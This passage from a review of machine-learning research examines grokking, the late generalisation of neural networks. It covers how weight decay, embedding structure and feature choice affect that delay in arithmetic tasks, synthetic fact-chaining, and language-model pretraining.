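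Trained on half the table for addition modulo 97, a simple network generalised after 2,460 epochs with the penalty, 6.3 times faster than the 15,540 it took with what the team call strong weight decay. The penalty sped up generalisation 1.5-fold in a small transformer and 2.3-fold in a larger one learning to add three-digit numbers. Trained on only 30% of the table, the simple network generalised after about 27,000 epochs with the penalty, but did not generalise within 50,000 with weight decay alone.

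The "strong" weight decay was λ = 0.1, a tenth of the usual value in grokking experiments, so the comparison favours the penalty. In a comparison with layer normalisation, the paper also gives 6,167 epochs for what appears to be the same penalised network, which would reduce the speed-up to about 2.5. Layer normalisation alone took 8,000 epochs.

Kazanskii's penalty pushes networks towards fewer dimensions, whereas Tiwari and colleagues report that theirs raised the effective number of dimensions from 135 to 443 out of 512. The measures differ, and 443 is doubtful because the team say they computed it from 256 examples, which cannot span more than 256 dimensions. Still, the two explanations conflict, and the speed-ups alone are not enough to choose between them. Tiwari and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because the penalty changed several properties at once.

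The random grouping required memorisation as well as constraining the geometry, whereas neither penalty requires memorisation. Howe therefore goes too far in concluding from the random grouping that geometry without the right content never suffices.

### Too many waves

Supplying the right features can fail if too many others come with them. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, gave a model fixed waves and trained only the weights that combine them. The task was subtraction modulo 97, with 40% of the table for training. Each feature was a cosine or sine of

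2π(ra + sb)/97

where r and s are whole numbers from −M to M. The wave with r = 1 and s = −1 gives the angle of a − b directly, so every version of the model contained the exact answer. The team then widened the range of available waves, keeping λ at 0.01.

| M | Independent features | Best held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,369 | 99.9% |
| 24 | 2,401 | 91.2% |
| 28 | 3,249 | 50.6% |
| 32 | 4,225 | 18.5% |
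| 40 | 6,561 | 6.6% |

Accuracy collapsed as the range widened, and no version showed a late recovery. The decline began while there were still fewer features than the 3,763 training cells, so having enough features to fit anything does not fully explain it. When the team kept M at 32 and left only 1,089 features on, accuracy returned to 100%.

Over the whole table, the waves are independent of each other. On a sample of cells they overlap, and the model can partly explain the answers with the wrong ones. Kam and colleagues describe this by splitting the correct solution into directions and measuring how strongly the training cells reveal each one. If that strength is μ, weight decay leaves a fraction

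(λ / (μ + λ))²

of the squared error in that direction when training has finished. With λ = 0.01, a direction with μ = 1 keeps about 0.01% of its error, while one with μ = 0.001 keeps 83%. Longer training cannot help, because the end point itself is wrong.

Xu, Vardi and Safran had proved that a model with fixed features can grok, with a delay that grows as 1/λ. Their experiments used random features. Kam and colleagues conclude that structured features remove this delay, so the model generalises either at once or not at all. They tested only one positive value of λ and expect a long delay to return as λ approaches zero. Their model also cannot adjust its features, unlike a network that receives seven circles and learns how to use them.

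### Embeddings from the wrong task

Embeddings that help a network grok one operation can hinder it on another. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained transformers on one operation modulo 97 until they grokked, then froze their embeddings and used them in new networks for other operations. Addition embeddings made networks grok subtraction sooner, and subtraction embeddings did the same for addition. Multiplication embeddings hindered both tasks, and embeddings from either task hindered multiplication.

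The team found that addition embeddings contained a few strong frequencies, while multiplication embeddings used all frequencies about equally. The renaming of symbols explains much of this difference. A wave that is clean when the numbers are in the order that suits multiplication looks irregular when they are in their usual order, so a Fourier transform spreads it over many frequencies.

Addition embeddings also helped with simple variants. A network learning 2a + b needed half the table when trained from scratch, but only 30% with frozen addition embeddings. For harder formulas, transfer often made learning harder. Networks trained from scratch learned a² − b² from 30% of the table, but those with frozen embeddings from any of the three basic operations needed 60% or more. For a³ + ab, a network trained from scratch needed 90%, and none with transferred embeddings generalised.

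Frozen embeddings with no order were less of an obstacle. Furuta and colleagues found that transformers still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication when their embeddings stayed at random starting values. Salah and Yevick had found the opposite for addition in a simpler network. The later layers may explain the difference. Furuta and colleagues' random embeddings had 128 numbers for each of 97 symbols, so they almost certainly pointed in independent directions. A later weight matrix could then map them to any arrangement the task required, including circles, which would make up for the lack of trained embeddings.

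## Images, text and language models

The experiments so far mostly used small networks trained on arithmetic tables whose rules the researchers already knew. Images and sentences follow no such simple rule, and large language models see most of their training text only once. Researchers have also found late generalisation outside arithmetic, but usually by choosing unusual training conditions or loosening the definition.

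### Digits, film reviews and molecules

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues looked for grokking in three standard machine-learning tasks. They delayed generalisation by using a small training set and multiplying the starting weights by a constant. They argue that a network groks when its weights are larger than generalisation requires.

| Task | Training examples | Starting weights | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
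| recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 of 60,000 | enlarged, 9 times in the decay sweep | varied | fitted quickly, generalised much later |
| judge whether film reviews are positive (IMDb) | 1,000 of 50,000 | 6 times | 1 | fitted within 100 steps, began to generalise around step 1,000 |
| predict how an electric field distorts a molecule (QM9) | 200 | 3 times | 0 | held-out loss fell sharply around step 10,000 |

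Only the digits provide evidence on the strength of decay. The time to generalise was roughly proportional to 1/λ for λ between 0.1 and 1, as it was in arithmetic. With weaker decay the network generalised sooner than this rule predicts, and very strong decay interfered with training.

The film-review result is harder to interpret because the two runs differed in both starting weights and weight decay. The comparison network, which generalised early, had ordinary starting weights and no weight decay. In the molecule task, neither network had weight decay, so something else must have produced the late improvement.

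The team attribute the need for enlarged weights to the data. They blended each digit image with a grid filled with its label, so that a picture of a 2 gradually became a block of 2s. Training and held-out loss hardly changed, even though the block shows the label directly, which suggests that raw pixels are already a good representation. The team estimate that better features raise accuracy from about 95% to 100% on digits, but from chance to 100% in arithmetic. A network that learns its features late therefore has little accuracy left to gain on digits.

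However, the blending experiment used all 60,000 images, and raw pixels may be a poorer starting point with only 1,000 images. The film-review network did learn an embedding for each word, but the team's analysis of representations doesn't cover it.

### Chaining facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found a long delay with ordinary starting weights in a task closer to language. They invented 2,000 entities and linked each to 20 others at random, which gave 40,000 basic facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all of these and on a sample of two-step facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the year Barack's wife was born. They tested whether the network could complete two-step facts it had not seen.

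The network fitted its training data by about step 14,000, but its held-out accuracy had not exceeded 9.2% by then. That accuracy became almost perfect after about 700,000 steps, 50 times as many. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, the shrinkage per step (ηλ) multiplied by the number of steps is about 7, if the learning rate stayed constant after its warm-up. The arithmetic experiments gave values from about 1 to 20.

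Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner. They report only the direction of the effect, not whether the time to generalise was proportional to 1/λ.

The mix of facts also mattered. With 18 two-step facts for every basic fact, the network reached 96.7% held-out accuracy before it had finished fitting its training data. When the team added entities but kept the ratio fixed, the delay, measured in passes through the data, hardly changed. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size.

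This result fits the circuit-efficiency account. For each basic fact, a memorising solution stores the fact and all its two-step facts, which makes 19 items at a ratio of 18. A generalising solution needs at most two copies of the basic fact. Adding entities increases the storage needed for both solutions by the same factor, so neither gains an advantage. In modular addition, by contrast, adding training cells increases only the storage needed for memorising.

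During the delay, the later layers changed most. The fifth layer already represented the intermediate entity (Michelle in the example), while the layers above it gradually learned to look up the second fact. The team did not test for ordered embeddings. They had linked the entities at random, so there was no line or circle for the embeddings to match. Grokking in this task seems to have consisted of building a lookup procedure rather than arranging symbols.

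Even after 2 million training steps, the network never learned to chain basic facts that appeared in none of its two-step training examples. It had stored those facts only in its lower layers, where the second reasoning step could not use them.

### Delays during pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. If the model trains on each passage only once, it has no fixed training set to fit before it generalises. Researchers therefore have to redefine grokking to look for it in pretraining.

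In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens. They tested whether the models could continue a random sequence by copying it from earlier in the input. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and jumped at about 15 billion. Dropout brought the jump forward to about 10 billion. Weight decay of 0.1 raised the final accuracy, but the team do not report that it made copying appear sooner.

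The resemblance to grokking is loose because predicting ordinary text and copying random tokens are different tasks. A model can learn a skill late without first memorising answers that the skill later replaces.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights that sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. Accuracy on related benchmark questions rose after memorisation, with a lag that varied by subject. In the meantime, different passages began to take more similar routes through the experts. The similarity of these routes had a correlation above 0.92 with benchmark accuracy in all four subjects, though each correlation was based on at most ten checkpoints.

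Li and colleagues' method probably exaggerates how sudden the improvement was. They grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, which makes accuracy within each group appear to jump. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also point out that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone.

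Muckatira and colleagues instead tested grammar directly during pretraining, by checking whether their models ranked correct phrases such as "this sketch" above incorrect ones such as "this sketches". They separated phrases that had appeared word for word in the training text from those that had not. In models with 60 million weights, accuracy on phrases from the training text reached 80% between 100 and 900 steps before accuracy on the others did, for five of the six kinds of grammar that met the team's criteria.

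Random divisions of the same size did not reproduce this lag. But phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which may be easier for other reasons, and random divisions do not control for that.

The team also compared the final layer's vectors for correct and incorrect sentences. The differences between these vectors spread over more directions after the models had generalised. In arithmetic, networks usually concentrate their features into fewer directions as they generalise, so this part of the pattern did not carry over.

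None of the three pretraining studies tested whether token embeddings became ordered, and only Lv and colleagues report comparing models with and without weight decay.

### Weight decay with and without repeated text

Other researchers have varied weight decay in language models without measuring a delay. They mostly compared the final loss on held-out text, and found that the best strength depends on how many times the model trains on the same data.

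*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison with models of 1 billion weights. Weight decay did not help models trained on 96 billion different tokens once, and they learned faster without it. It did improve the final results when the models were trained on 1 billion tokens 96 times.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on 200 million tokens repeated 8 to 16 times. The best λ was 0.8 for a model with 150 million weights and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion. The usual value is 0.1, which *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also found too weak to prevent overfitting on repeated text. At the larger model's peak learning rate of 0.001, a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 220 steps. Language models trained repeatedly on a small dataset therefore benefit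 from decay at least as strong as in the standard grokking experiments.

The length of training matters too. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different values of λ and then fine-tuned them on other tasks.

| Model | Training tokens per weight | Best λ for held-out loss | Best λ after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
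| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The model trained longest did best with much weaker decay. This may explain why decay didn't help the models trained on a single pass through 96 billion tokens, since that is 96 tokens per weight. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), λ = 0.5 likewise beat 0.1 in most runs but not in the longest.

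Han and colleagues also provide the closest evidence at this scale that weight decay makes representations more orderly. In models trained with stronger decay, linear classifiers identified the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the model's internal vectors. These models also had a smaller gap between training and held-out loss. But Han and colleagues ran the classifiers only on fully pretrained models and did not examine how the token embeddings were arranged, so their results don't show when the order appeared or whether it caused the better performance after fine-tuning.

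Weight decay may still matter in a single pass over the data because it erases old information. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that the strength of decay affects how models forget individual examples. Strong decay can also make training unstable. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that the loss spikes more often at higher λ, across transformers with five kinds of normalisation.

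### What decay does to token embeddings

In most arithmetic experiments, AdamW applies weight decay to the embeddings along with all the other weights. Some language-model developers have stopped doing this. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports turning off weight decay for token embeddings because it made them so small that gradients in the early layers grew.

Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, tested this choice by training small networks of the same design with and without decay on the embeddings. Decaying them raised the pretraining loss by 0.04 to 0.06. It also kept their size stable. If random gradient noise dominates the updates to a weight, its typical size under AdamW settles at

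√(η / (2λ))

For η = 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, the predicted size is about 0.045, far below the limit of 1/λ = 10 for a weight that the gradient pushes steadily in one direction. The decayed embeddings of common tokens stayed within 5% of the predicted size, while those without decay reached about three times that size and were still growing.

Embeddings trained without weight decay were at a disadvantage when the researchers later replaced the vocabulary and made the network relearn it. The new embeddings were as large as the old ones, so a fixed learning rate changed them by a smaller proportion at each step. These experiments show how decay affects the size of embeddings, but not whether it arranges them by meaning.

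Predicted and measured shrinkage match most clearly for weights that receive no gradient. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, found 251 input embeddings in OLMoE that had almost vanished. None of their tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million training tokens. Nearly all these embeddings had lengths of about 3 × 10⁻¹², compared with 0.11 to 0.60 for tokens in the sample. Summing ηλ over the training run predicts shrinkage by a factor of about e²⁶ to e²⁷, which agrees with the measured lengths.

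This confirms the formula for idle weights over a training run of 5 trillion tokens. It also shows that decay alone cannot order embeddings.

In some models that use gates instead of ordinary attention, a single token whose embedding has vanished can produce gradients so large that the training software discards the whole update. The problem did not occur in any of the 101 models that use the same embeddings for input and output, because those embeddings keep receiving gradients from the output side.

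### Which findings hold at scale

| Finding from arithmetic | Other small-scale tasks | Language-model pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Networks generalise long after fitting their data | reproduced with synthetic facts, and with digits and reviews after enlarging the starting weights | looser forms only |
| Stronger decay brings generalisation forward | reproduced with digits and synthetic facts | not shown; one study of copying reports higher final accuracy but no earlier jump |
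| Time to generalise is proportional to 1/λ | reproduced with digits over a tenfold range | not tested |
| Idle weights shrink at the rate ηλ | – | confirmed for unseen tokens |
| Embeddings become ordered as the network generalises | not tested | not tested |
| Holding the weight norm low removes most of the delay | not tested | not tested |
| Supplying ordered embeddings shortens the delay | not tested | not tested |

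The table covers only the studies described in this section. Han and colleagues already have models that differ mainly in λ, which is the kind needed to fill one of the gaps. Testing such models at intermediate checkpoints would show whether stronger decay makes particular skills appear sooner. Comparing their token embeddings at the same checkpoints would show whether the embeddings become more ordered as those skills develop.
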